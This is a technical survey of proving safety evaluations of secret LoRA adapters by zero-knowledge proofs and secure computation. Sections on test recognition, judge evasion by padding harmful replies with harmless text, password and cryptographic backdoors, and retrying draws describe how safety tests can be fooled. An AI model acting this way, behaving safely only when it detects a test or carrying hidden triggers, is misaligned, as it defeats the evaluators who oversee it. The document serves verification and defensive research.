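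If the owner publishes the replies, nobody needs a proof of the judge's verdicts. The verifier checks that the committed adapter produced the replies, then scores them with any judge or reads them directly. The verifier can also rescore them later with a better judge.

If the owner published the model's replies to weapons questions, a failed test would make instructions for building weapons public. The replies may also reveal personal data from the adapter's training data, and competitors could use them to copy the model. The owner could show the replies only to an auditor, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor's verdicts.

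If the replies stay completely secret, the judge has to run inside the proof. The developer must fix the judge before the draw so that the owner can't choose a lenient one after seeing the replies. There are three main kinds of judge.

*A string rule* looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Proving its result takes very little computation, since searching a 100-token reply for 50 five-token phrases takes at most about 25,000 comparisons, while the model performs billions of multiplications for every token. But the rule makes obvious mistakes. If the list includes "I'm sorry", a reply that apologizes for the delay and then gives the requested instructions counts as a refusal. A refusal in unexpected words counts as unsafe.

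A classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It is usually much smaller than the model it judges, but its proving time doesn't shrink in proportion to its size. *zkLLMPoT* estimates that a model with 1/104 as many parameters takes about 1/8 as long to prove. A small classifier could therefore add about 12% to the proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model if both read the same text.

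A language model can judge replies in context. The proof only needs to cover one pass of the model over the prompt, the reply and a question such as "Is this reply harmful?", and show that "no" scores higher than "yes".

Liao and colleagues proved the output of a similar judge, a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a numerical score. Generating a complete proof took 50 seconds for a judge with 1 billion parameters and a text of 256 tokens, and 206 seconds for one with 8 billion parameters and 512 tokens. Checking the proofs took 2 to 5 seconds.

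The rounded judges chose the same reply as the originals in 93.5% to 99% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model and the length of the text. But a safety test compares a single score with a threshold, so the error in the score itself matters. For the largest judge, the average error rose from 0.11 at 128 tokens to 2.33 at 1,024 tokens. The developer should therefore choose the threshold using the rounded judge.

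The proofs by Liao and colleagues also don't cover the steps that turn text into tokens and tokens into numbers. An owner who keeps the replies secret could therefore give the judge model the numbers for a polite refusal instead of the real reply. An evaluation proof has to show that the judge model received the reply the adapted model produced. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the owner must also prove that both lists of tokens represent the same text.

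The developer could avoid this last difficulty by using the base model without the adapter as the judge. It has the same vocabulary as the adapted model, and its weights are already public. The developer could test in advance whether it judges replies well enough.

A proof of the judge's verdict can't correct the judge's mistakes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tested classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and found gaps in every one that could let harmful content through. To check for such mistakes, the owner could reveal a few of the hidden replies to a human auditor. These should be chosen using a new random number, generated after the owner has committed to all the replies.

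### Fixing the random choices

Always choosing the most likely token makes the replies reproducible but can hide harmful behaviour. In the example above, the model with a 60% chance of starting a refusal would refuse every time in the test, but if the phone samples tokens at random, it would start with "Sure" 40% of the time. The test should therefore use the same sampling settings as the deployed model.

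The owner must not choose the seeds. If each prompt has a 30% chance of producing an unsafe reply, an owner who can pick the seed for each prompt will find a safe reply after 1.4 tries on average, and could pass the whole test with no unsafe replies. Each seed should come from a hash of the public random number, the commitment and the prompt's number. If the developer wants several replies to the same prompt to catch rarer failures, each reply needs its own seed and proof.

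South and colleagues avoided this problem in their image generator by treating the random starting points as inputs and proving only how the model turned them into images. This works for a test of particular starting points, but a verifier who wants to know how often the model produces bad images also needs to know that the owner didn't handpick the points.

### Other audits of secret models and data

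ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets an auditor ask for more than a test score. The provider first commits to the training data and the weights and proves that the weights came from training on this data. The auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the provider computes it privately and publishes the result with a proof. For an adapter, the function could count unsafe replies, but the researchers tested ZkAudit only on image classifiers and a film recommender.

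One audit checked whether a recommender was ranking a film lower than it should. The proof estimated the film's position by comparing it with a random sample of other films. A sample of 600, enough to estimate the position to within 5 percentage points, cost $0.42. Reducing the margin to 1 point took a sample of 14,979 and cost $10.59. Another audit checked whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work, and cost $108 in total.

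In federated evaluation, the test data are secret instead of the model. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) has each device prove that a shared model's loss on its local data is below a threshold, without revealing the loss. Generating a proof took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a handwritten digit task. A developer could use this method to learn whether an update works well on users' own data. The method would not work as a safety test of a private adapter, because an owner who supplies the test data can choose easy examples.

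Other work concerns narrower legal requirements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree satisfied fairness constraints during training. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a software framework for producing such proofs routinely and applies it to audits of financial risk. Hardware attestation is a faster alternative. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run safety benchmarks inside a protected chip.

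No published system seems to have proved a safety evaluation of a LoRA-adapted language model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that LoRA fine-tuning was done correctly, but not how the resulting model responds to harmful requests. Building the missing system would mean adding adapter layers to a zero-knowledge inference proof for an ordinary phone model and connecting the model's hidden replies to a judge whose computation is also proved. Researchers have demonstrated inference proofs and judge proofs at useful sizes, but only separately.

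## What a proven evaluation result shows

Suppose an evaluation proof correctly shows that the committed adapter produced 500 replies, that the prompts were chosen by a fair random draw after the owner committed to the adapter, and that the judge labelled none of the replies unsafe. The adapter could still help its owner build a weapon, because the proof covers only these prompts and this judge's verdicts.

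### The failure rate on the test pool

If an adapter fails on a share p of the prompts in the pool, the probability that it passes 500 random prompts without a failure is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. For p = 0.6%, this is 4.9%. A verifier who sees no failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the pool is below about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a small trial without complications doesn't show that the risk is zero.

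The 95% means that an adapter above the bound would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. The chance that a particular adapter with a clean result is bad also depends on how many of the submitted adapters are bad.

If the proof shows only that at most k replies were unsafe, the verifier has to assume that exactly k were. For 500 prompts, the bound is then about 0.95% for k = 1, 1.25% for k = 2 and 2.1% for k = 5.

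Rare failures need much larger tests. The last column of this table uses figures from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 500 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |

At 131 seconds per text, which is zkLLMPoT's estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model, 30,000 proofs would keep one machine busy for about 45 days.

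A persistent user may get a harmful reply even from an adapter with a low failure rate. Suppose that every harmful request has a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful reply, depending on the random seed. The adapter has an 8% chance of completing a 500-prompt test without a harmful reply, but a user who sends the same request 100 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) similarly reports that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk in use.

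### Prompts that the pool leaves out

The 0.6% bound applies only to the pool. As Kaur points out, a model could fail mainly on requests that are very rare in the test but very common in use, and a clean result would not bound how often users see those failures.

Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Real attacks may also look nothing like ordinary queries, so this result doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

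A pool written from templates covers even less. Suppose 500 prompts consist of 25 variants of each of 20 templates, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1. By Kaur's correction, the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. If the draw was random, the bound for the pool is still 0.6%, but the bound for the wider range of requests the templates represent is about 2%.

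Whether a model refuses can depend on the language of the request, the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) and the length of the conversation. Kaur cites published attacks that work by translating a request, encoding it, putting it in the past tense or turning it into role-play. A test with short English prompts and one system prompt provides no bound for any other setting, and a phone's owner may be able to change the system prompt.

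Mixing the settings in one pool isn't enough either. If one language makes up 0.1% of the pool, an adapter that fails on every prompt in that language still has a 61% chance of passing. A developer who wants the 0.6% bound for every combination of ten languages, five system prompts and three conversation lengths needs 500 prompts for each of the 150 combinations, or 75,000 in total.

### Trying until one test succeeds

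An adapter that fails on 1% of the pool passes 500 randomly drawn prompts with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the owner can draw 100 independent sets of 500 prompts, the probability of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁰⁰, or about 48%. Proving takes a lot of compute, but the owner can find a set that passes just by running the model, and then generate a proof only for that set.

The same thing can happen without cheating. If 10,000 owners each submit one adapter with a 1% failure rate, about 66 adapters will pass.

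If the public register lists 100 attempts, the verifier can divide the permitted 5% error by 100, which raises the bound from 0.6% to 1.5%. Alternatively, a test of 757 prompts keeps the chance that an adapter that fails on 1% of prompts passes at least one of 100 attempts below 5%. Correcting for retries therefore takes little extra testing, as long as the verifier knows how many there were.

An owner could hide attempts by registering under several names. Charging a fee before each draw would make this expensive. An adapter that fails on 1% of prompts needs 152 attempts on average to pass, compared with 1.05 for one that fails on 0.01%. With a $10 fee, the owner of the worse adapter would pay about $1,520 on average, and the owner of the better one $10.50. That might deter a hobbyist, but not someone for whom a passing adapter is worth far more than $1,520.

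Allowing one draw per commitment achieves little by itself, since an owner can make many commitments to the same weights. Using one draw for all adapters registered in the same month would work better. Copies of an adapter would then be tested on the same prompts and mostly pass or fail together, so an owner would need more than eight years to get 100 independent draws.

Owners could also run several tests and publish only the best result. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories and pass criteria in advance, as researchers do for drug trials.

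### Known tests and recognizable tests

If the pool is public, an owner can run every prompt in it before committing and train the adapter to refuse them all. Drawing the test prompts at random doesn't prevent this, because the adapter has been trained on the whole pool. Its failure rate on the pool does fall close to zero, but that rate is no longer evidence about other prompts.

South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a test set off the internet. But in an ordinary evaluation proof, the model's owner needs the prompts to run the model, so each prompt stays secret only until its first use. A pool of 10,000 prompts would last for only 20 tests of 500 prompts each, unless the parties used joint computation to keep the prompts secret from the model's owner.

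Secret prompts may still be recognizable as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal values of each of six models. Its accuracy score was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An owner could exploit this by training an adapter to refuse harmful requests only when they look like a test. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

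It is less clear how much this matters for models without such training. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But the paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### When the judge is wrong

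A judge that misses harmful replies weakens the bound. If it misses a share m of them, 500 clean verdicts show only that p × (1 − m) is below 0.6%.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 replies, half of which people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories, which did not change the human labels. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after the original replies. The table combines the results for three of the judges with the formula above.

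| Judge | Form of the replies | Harmful replies missed | Bound after 500 clean verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original | 2% | 0.61% |
| WildGuard | Story | 12% | 0.68% |
| HarmBench judge | Original | 12% | 0.68% |
| HarmBench judge | Story | 36% | 0.93% |
| ShieldGemma | Original | 50% | 1.2% |
| ShieldGemma | Story | 70% | 2.0% |
| WildGuard | Harmless text added | 100% | None |

The samples are small (2% is one reply out of 50), and the bounds assume that the judge misses harm at the same rate in the evaluation as in these samples. The last row is the most worrying because an owner who knows which judge the test uses could train an adapter to surround every harmful answer with harmless text.

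Other recent error rates fall within this range. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 verdicts and found that the judge had missed 26 of the harmful replies, or about 13%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognize explicit content such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

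False alarms can also hide real failures. WildGuard flagged 12% of the safe replies in the original test. At that rate, a perfectly safe adapter would get about 60 flags on 500 prompts, give or take 7. The developer would have to allow at least that many, and the five extra flags from an adapter with a 1% failure rate would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. Plain refusals probably cause fewer false alarms than the replies in that test.

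Automatic judges may make more errors on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 such replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Because people labelled only flagged replies, the study provides little evidence of how much harm judges miss.

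The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful replies from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which figure was most accurate. When fixing the judge for a proof, the developer should therefore also fix the exact wording of its instructions and check the resulting judgments against human labels.

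### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Random prompts also won't reveal behaviour that depends on a password. An owner could train an adapter to refuse every harmful request unless it contains a particular string of 20 random letters. The test prompts would almost certainly not contain that string, and the owner could start using the string once the adapter had passed.

Someone with the weights might still find the password. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied whether a malicious trainer can prevent that. Their results are for classifiers with two possible labels, such as approving or rejecting a loan.

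The first backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can create. The trainer adds a small network that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The trainer of a bank's loan classifier could sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

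This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Without the secret key, even someone who has the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, although they might notice the signature-checking network.

The second construction also hides the backdoor from people who inspect the weights, but only in very simple networks. The main example has one hidden layer. Each unit in it computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a vector of random weights and b is a random number. Training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer picks a secret vector s and chooses the weights g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus one half for every unit. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by about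 half a period, which reverses the sign of every unit's output and therefore the classifier's answer.

Telling the backdoored weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training would therefore not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered how the trainer generated those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. They call the construction a proof of concept, since training in practice usually changes the initial random weights.

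Neither result applies directly to LoRA adapters. The first requires adding a separate network, but an adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices. Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that such changes could check a signature. The second requires the random weights to stay unchanged after they are drawn, whereas LoRA training changes both A and B. But an owner can set A and B by hand instead of training them, so these differences don't rule out an undetectable backdoor in an adapter.

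*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) comes closer to language models. It shows that a trainer can hide backdoors from people who have the weights, after any kind of training, if the trainer then scrambles the network with indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic method. The paper leaves open whether a weaker method would be enough.

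Defenders have better prospects against backdoors created only through the labels of training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule that triggers the backdoor. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker. The proof doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. One way to get them is to search the weights for inputs that set off the backdoor, but a verifier who has only a commitment can't search the weights.

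### What full access would add

Most of these limits also apply to ordinary evaluations by people who have the weights. These evaluators face the same sampling bounds and errors by the judge, their tests may be just as recognizable, and they can't find a cryptographic backdoor either. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. An evaluation proof at least prevents the owner from inventing a score and ties the result to particular weights.

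Secrecy mainly takes away the ability to search for failures. In adaptive red-teaming, testers use each reply to decide what to try next. In Kaur's illustrative example, such a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing is then as informative as about 4,400 clean replies in a fixed test distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the rate for acceptable models were 85% instead of 10%, five campaigns that found nothing would together be weaker evidence than one in the original example.

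An owner could allow adaptive testing by answering prompts immediately and proving the replies later. But the owner would see the testers' methods and could limit the number of attempts. Some attacks, such as Best-of-N, need thousands of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ran Best-of-N with up to 10,000 variations of a request. Other attacks, such as GCG, use the weights to choose which words to add to a request.

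Access to the weights also allows testers to examine or change the model's internal values. Hua and colleagues changed these values in the model they had trained to recognize tests, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An owner could prove the result of a specified internal measurement, much as ZkAudit lets an auditor request any function of the weights. But the auditor would have to decide what to measure without first exploring the model.

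Hiding the replies makes it even harder to ask useful follow-up questions. A tester who sees a reply begin to comply and then stop can rephrase the request or continue the conversation, but a verifier who learns only that at most k replies were unsafe doesn't know which requests to pursue. If the owner publishes the replies, the verifier can ask follow-up questions, but each answer needs a new proof.

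## Evaluating a secret adapter on secret prompts by joint computation

In an evaluation proof, the adapter's owner sees every prompt and can prepare the next adapter for those prompts. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets the parties run the same test without showing the owner the prompts or the evaluator the weights. The parties can choose who learns the replies. If only the evaluator does, the evaluator can judge each reply outside the joint computation and choose the next prompt, while the owner learns nothing about the replies or the prompts. If the replies might contain personal data from the adapter's training, the parties can instead run the judge inside the joint computation and reveal only the number of unsafe replies, though this adds the judge's computation to the MPC.

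Systems of this kind can still reveal the length of a text and the number of tokens, as Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. An evaluator could hide prompt lengths by padding all prompts to the same length.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

Each party can add shares without communicating with the other, but to multiply two secrets they use a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The parties receive shares of all three before the computation starts, and neither party knows the numbers themselves.

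Suppose the owner has a weight w = 7 and the evaluator has an input x = 5. They split these numbers into shares modulo 101:

| Number | Owner's share | Evaluator's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| x | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 10 | 95 | 4 |
| c | 70 | 43 | 12 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The owner gets 10 and 80, and the evaluator gets 95 and 22.
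2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that w − a = 4 and x − b = 1.
3. Since w = a + 4 and x = b + 1, the product wx equals c + 4b + a + 4. The owner computes 70 + 40 + 50 + 4 = 164, which is 63. The evaluator computes 43 + 380 + 54 = 477, which is 73. Only the owner adds the final 4.

The new shares, 63 and 73, add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct product. The evaluator has learned that w − a = 4, but every possible weight fits this equation with exactly one value of a, so the evaluator still knows nothing about w. The parties must use a new triple for each multiplication, because if they used the same a for another weight, the difference between the two revealed numbers would be the difference between the two weights.

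The same method works for whole matrices with a single exchange of messages, as *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes. The result then needs rounding, because MPC stores fractions as whole numbers. With two decimal places, 1.5 becomes 150 and 2.5 becomes 250. Their product, 37,500, stands for 3.7500, so the parties must shorten it to 375 to return to two decimal places. They can't do this exactly by each rounding their own share, so this step needs messages too.

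Public base weights save a lot of this work. To multiply x by a public weight of 3, each party triples its own share of x. The owner gets 270, which is 68 modulo 101, and the evaluator gets 48. The results add up to 116, which is 15 modulo 101. The parties can therefore compute Wx without any triples, and use them only for the adapter's term, BAx, and for products of activations inside attention.

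Computing BAx takes two multiplications in a row, each followed by rounding. Tang and colleagues studied this sequence to speed up MPC by replacing large matrices with low-rank factors. They found that the extra messages could cancel out the gain, since one exchange between Southern California and Seattle took almost 35 milliseconds. They therefore skip the first rounding, remove more digits in the second, and overlap some of the communication with computation. Their low-rank models then ran up to 33% faster than the full-rank versions. An adapter could use the same methods, although it adds a low-rank term to the full matrix instead of replacing it.

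### Softmax, activations and function secret sharing

To compute an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the parties have to determine whether the input is negative. The sign depends on whether the two shares wrap around when added, so neither party can find it alone. Traditional protocols work through the binary digits of the shares in several rounds of messages. Softmax is harder still because it requires finding the largest score in each row, computing an exponential for every score, and dividing.

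Das and colleagues explain that matrix products usually take longer than a model's other steps, but that MPC reverses this because a matrix product needs one round of messages and the other steps need many. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) tested the MPC system SIGMA on BERT-base, a small text model, and found that these other steps took 56% of the running time. Matrix products still take a substantial share, which Tang and colleagues measured at 36% to 51% of the running time in their tests.

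*Function secret sharing* reduces the number of messages by preparing for these steps in advance. In *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation*, Boyle, Chandran and colleagues describe how to evaluate a function on a masked input, x + r, where r is a random number chosen before the computation.

For example, take the numbers 0 to 7, with 4 to 7 standing for −4 to −1, and let r = 3. A dealer who knows r writes down whether x is negative for every possible masked value, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The dealer then splits this table into two random-looking ones and gives one to each party:

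| Masked value x + r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x negative? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner's table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluator's table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the secret x is 6, which stands for −2, the masked value is 9, or 1 modulo 8. The parties reveal this 1, but no one can learn anything about x from it without knowing r. Each party then looks up column 1 in its own table. The owner finds 1 and the evaluator finds 0. The bits differ, so x is negative, but neither party can tell this from its own bit. The two bits are shares of the answer, which the parties can use in the next step.

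A full table for 64-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ columns. Function secret sharing replaces it with two short keys, from which each party can compute the entry it needs. But the parties need new keys for every value at every such step, so the total key material is enormous. They also have to trust the dealer, because a dealer who told one party the masks would reveal the secrets.

### Systems and their measurements

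The table shows four systems that have run LLaMA-7B, an older open model with 7 billion parameters. All four assume semi-honest parties. The figures for PUMA, BumbleBee and SIGMA come from Das and colleagues. The SIGMA row covers models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Parties | Time | Data exchanged | Key material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three | 164 s per additional token | 2.1 GB | – |
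| BumbleBee (2025) | Two | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | – |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s per pass, without preparation | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Two and a dealer | 8.9 s per pass of 64 tokens, without preparation | – | 134 GB |

PUMA splits the data among three computers, which makes the protocol more efficient but requires that they don't pool their shares. BumbleBee multiplies matrices using homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and uses secret sharing for the other steps. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, while SIGMA and FuseFSS used graphics cards.

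FuseFSS replaces SIGMA's separate protocols for each kind of function with a common procedure. Each function evaluation uses at most one combined set of comparisons and one table lookup, followed by a short calculation on shares. On the same machines, SIGMA needed 10.9 seconds and 146 GB of keys for the 64-token pass. For Llama 3.1-8B, FuseFSS took 10.6 seconds and needed 160 GB. The gains were larger on small models. FuseFSS ran GPT-2 on 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds, compared with 1.42 for SIGMA, and reduced the keys from 15.3 GB to 11.9 GB.

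These online times can be misleading because they exclude the time needed to generate and send the keys. Generating the keys for the 64-token LLaMA-7B pass took another 5.1 seconds. Sending all 134 GB of them over the 9.4 Gb/s connection that Das and colleagues use in their projections would take nearly two minutes, about 13 times as long as the computation itself. Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public by default. That suits the base model, but testing a secret adapter would need additional secret multiplications to compute BAx.

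A ranking of all the systems would mean little. Das and colleagues compared 62 of them in pairs and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had matching models, security assumptions and measurement methods.

The largest ordinary dense model in their collection, which runs to July 2026, is still the 13-billion-parameter model that SIGMA ran in 2024. Dense models in the 2025 and 2026 papers had 7 to 8 billion parameters. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which only about 2.8 billion are used for each token.

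A mixture-of-experts model adds a privacy problem because the choice of experts depends on the prompt. An owner who could see which weights were used would learn something about the prompt. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the parties select the expert's weights under encryption and then compute only that expert. It reports that, with this method, a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long to run.

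Researchers have run larger models with weaker protection. FLUTE handled 70 billion parameters but encrypted only part of the computation. *Maverick* and a similar system, MOSAIC, ran Qwen2.5-72B by running the nonlinear steps on a trusted computer and the masked matrix products on untrusted graphics cards. The trusted computer sees the intermediate values, so an owner and an evaluator who distrust each other would have no place to run it that both accept.

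### The cost of a safety test

A test with 500 prompts and 100-token replies generates 50,000 tokens. This would take one installation about 95 days at PUMA's speed for additional tokens, and about 16 months at BumbleBee's speed. NEXUS, which relies on homomorphic encryption, can process 32 prompts together. Das and colleagues report that it takes 52 seconds per token for each prompt in a batch, compared with about 28 minutes for a single prompt. At the batch speed, the whole test would take about 30 days on four A100 graphics cards.

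An evaluator could avoid most of this work by measuring the loss on prewritten refusals instead. This test is rougher but needs only one pass per prompt. At FuseFSS's speed for 64-token texts, 500 passes through LLaMA-7B would take about 74 minutes but use up 67 TB of keys.

Das and colleagues extrapolated from each system's published results to larger models. They estimate that SIGMA would need about 115 seconds and 1.4 TB of keys for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, while PUMA would need about 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee 2.3 hours. No system has yet run a model of that size with full protection.

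A phone couldn't easily take part in such a computation, but its owner could send one share of the adapter to each of two servers run by different organizations. Tang and colleagues describe this arrangement for model providers and users in general. For a rank-16 adapter on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each share would be about 67 MB with 64-bit numbers. The evaluator would also send one share of the prompts to each server, and the adapter and prompts would stay secret as long as the servers didn't collude.

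### ZKLoRA

*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) describes a system designed specifically for secret adapters that avoids nearly all of this overhead. It considers a user who wants to try an outside contributor's adapter before paying for it, and a contributor who wants to keep the weights secret until the user pays. Roy and colleagues presented the system at a machine-learning workshop in July 2025.

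The user runs the public base model on their own computer. When the computation reaches a matrix with an adapter, the user sends the input x to the contributor, who returns BAx. The user adds this to Wx and continues to the next layer. Afterwards, the contributor generates a zero-knowledge proof for each adapted matrix, showing that the returned values follow from x and the secret A and B. If any proof fails, the user rejects the adapter.

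Roy and colleagues tested this with three texts of five tokens each. The totals in the last column assume that the contributor generates the proofs one after another.

| Base model | Adapted matrices | Average weights per adapted matrix | Proving time per matrix | Total proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 24 | 24,576 | 31.6 s | 13 min |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 49,152 | 34.9 s | 28 min |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 32 | 26,624 | 31.0 s | 17 min |
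| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 163,840 | 47.7 s | 25 min |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 327,680 | 73.7 s | 39 min |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80 | 147,456 | 46.9 s | 63 min |

Preparing the proof system took another 37 to 86 seconds per matrix. Checking a proof took 1 to 2 seconds, so the user could check all 80 proofs for the largest model in under three minutes. The time per proof depends on the adapter's size and very little on the base model's size, because the proofs don't cover the base model's computation.

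The user sees both x and BAx, which can reveal BA. The paper describes sending these values but doesn't mention masking or encrypting them. Take the small adapter from the chapter on closeness, with B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, 0). The user sends x = (1, 1) and receives (3, 6), then sends (2, 1) and receives (6, 12). Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that (1, 0) gives (3, 6), the first column of BA. Subtracting the second pair from twice the first shows that (0, 1) gives (0, 0), the second column. The user now knows all of BA without having seen A or B.

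In general, if the inputs form the columns of an invertible matrix X and the replies form the columns of a matrix Y, then Y = BAX and

BA = YX⁻¹

Recovering a matrix with 4,096 columns requires 4,096 linearly independent inputs. Each token position provides one input to every adapted matrix, so the user can collect data on all the matrices at the same time. With batches of 15 tokens, as in the experiment, the user would need at least 274 batches. A safety test with 50,000 tokens would provide about 12 times as many inputs as needed, although some might not be independent. Rounding would introduce small errors, which the user could reduce by using the extra inputs.

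A dishonest user doesn't even need suitable texts, because the protocol doesn't require the activations the user sends to come from the base model. Roy and colleagues leave committing to those activations for future work. The user could send (1, 0, 0, …), then (0, 1, 0, …), and so on, to read BA one column at a time, and having BA is as good as having the adapter.

ZKLoRA's claim to verify an adapter without exposing its weights therefore holds for the proofs but not for the whole protocol. Even a 15-token test reveals part of the adapter. If the adapter's rank is 15 or less, the replies usually reveal every direction in which BA can move the layer's output, though not which inputs cause which movements.

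The prompts aren't secret either. If the first layer has an adapter, the contributor receives values that depend only on the prompt and the public base weights, and could work out the tokens by trying the possibilities. Das and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct prompts from such intermediate values. Roy and colleagues list protecting the user's inputs as another task for future work.

Masking x would protect the prompts but not the adapter, since the user would still obtain BAx. To protect both, the parties would have to keep BAx in shares. Neither would then know the input to the next layer, so they would also have to compute the rest of the base model jointly. ZKLoRA is fast because it avoids this joint computation.

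### When a party cheats

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties and 4 protect against malicious ones (the other 3 were unclear). A semi-honest protocol gives an evaluator little reason to believe a good result. Suppose that on one prompt the model's score for starting a refusal is 10.0 and its score for "Sure" is 10.2, both split into shares. The owner can add 1 to their share of the refusal score on every prompt without knowing either score. On this prompt, that raises the refusal score to 11.0, so the evaluator sees a refusal.

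To detect such changes, the parties can attach a *tag* to every secret number. The tag is the number multiplied by a key that neither party knows, and the parties hold both the tag and the key in shares. With a key of 13, the tag for the number 35 is 35 × 13 = 455, which is 51 modulo 101. If the owner adds 5 to the number, the correct tag increases by 65. The owner doesn't know the key, so they can only guess this amount, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Real systems use much larger numbers.

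Every number now comes with a second one, so the parties must process at least twice as much data, and function secret sharing needs keys that produce tagged results. *Shark* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for two parties and reports improvements of up to 2,300 times over earlier work. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls *Shark* the state of the art for malicious parties, and adapts a comparison method whose ordinary version needs keys half the usual size.

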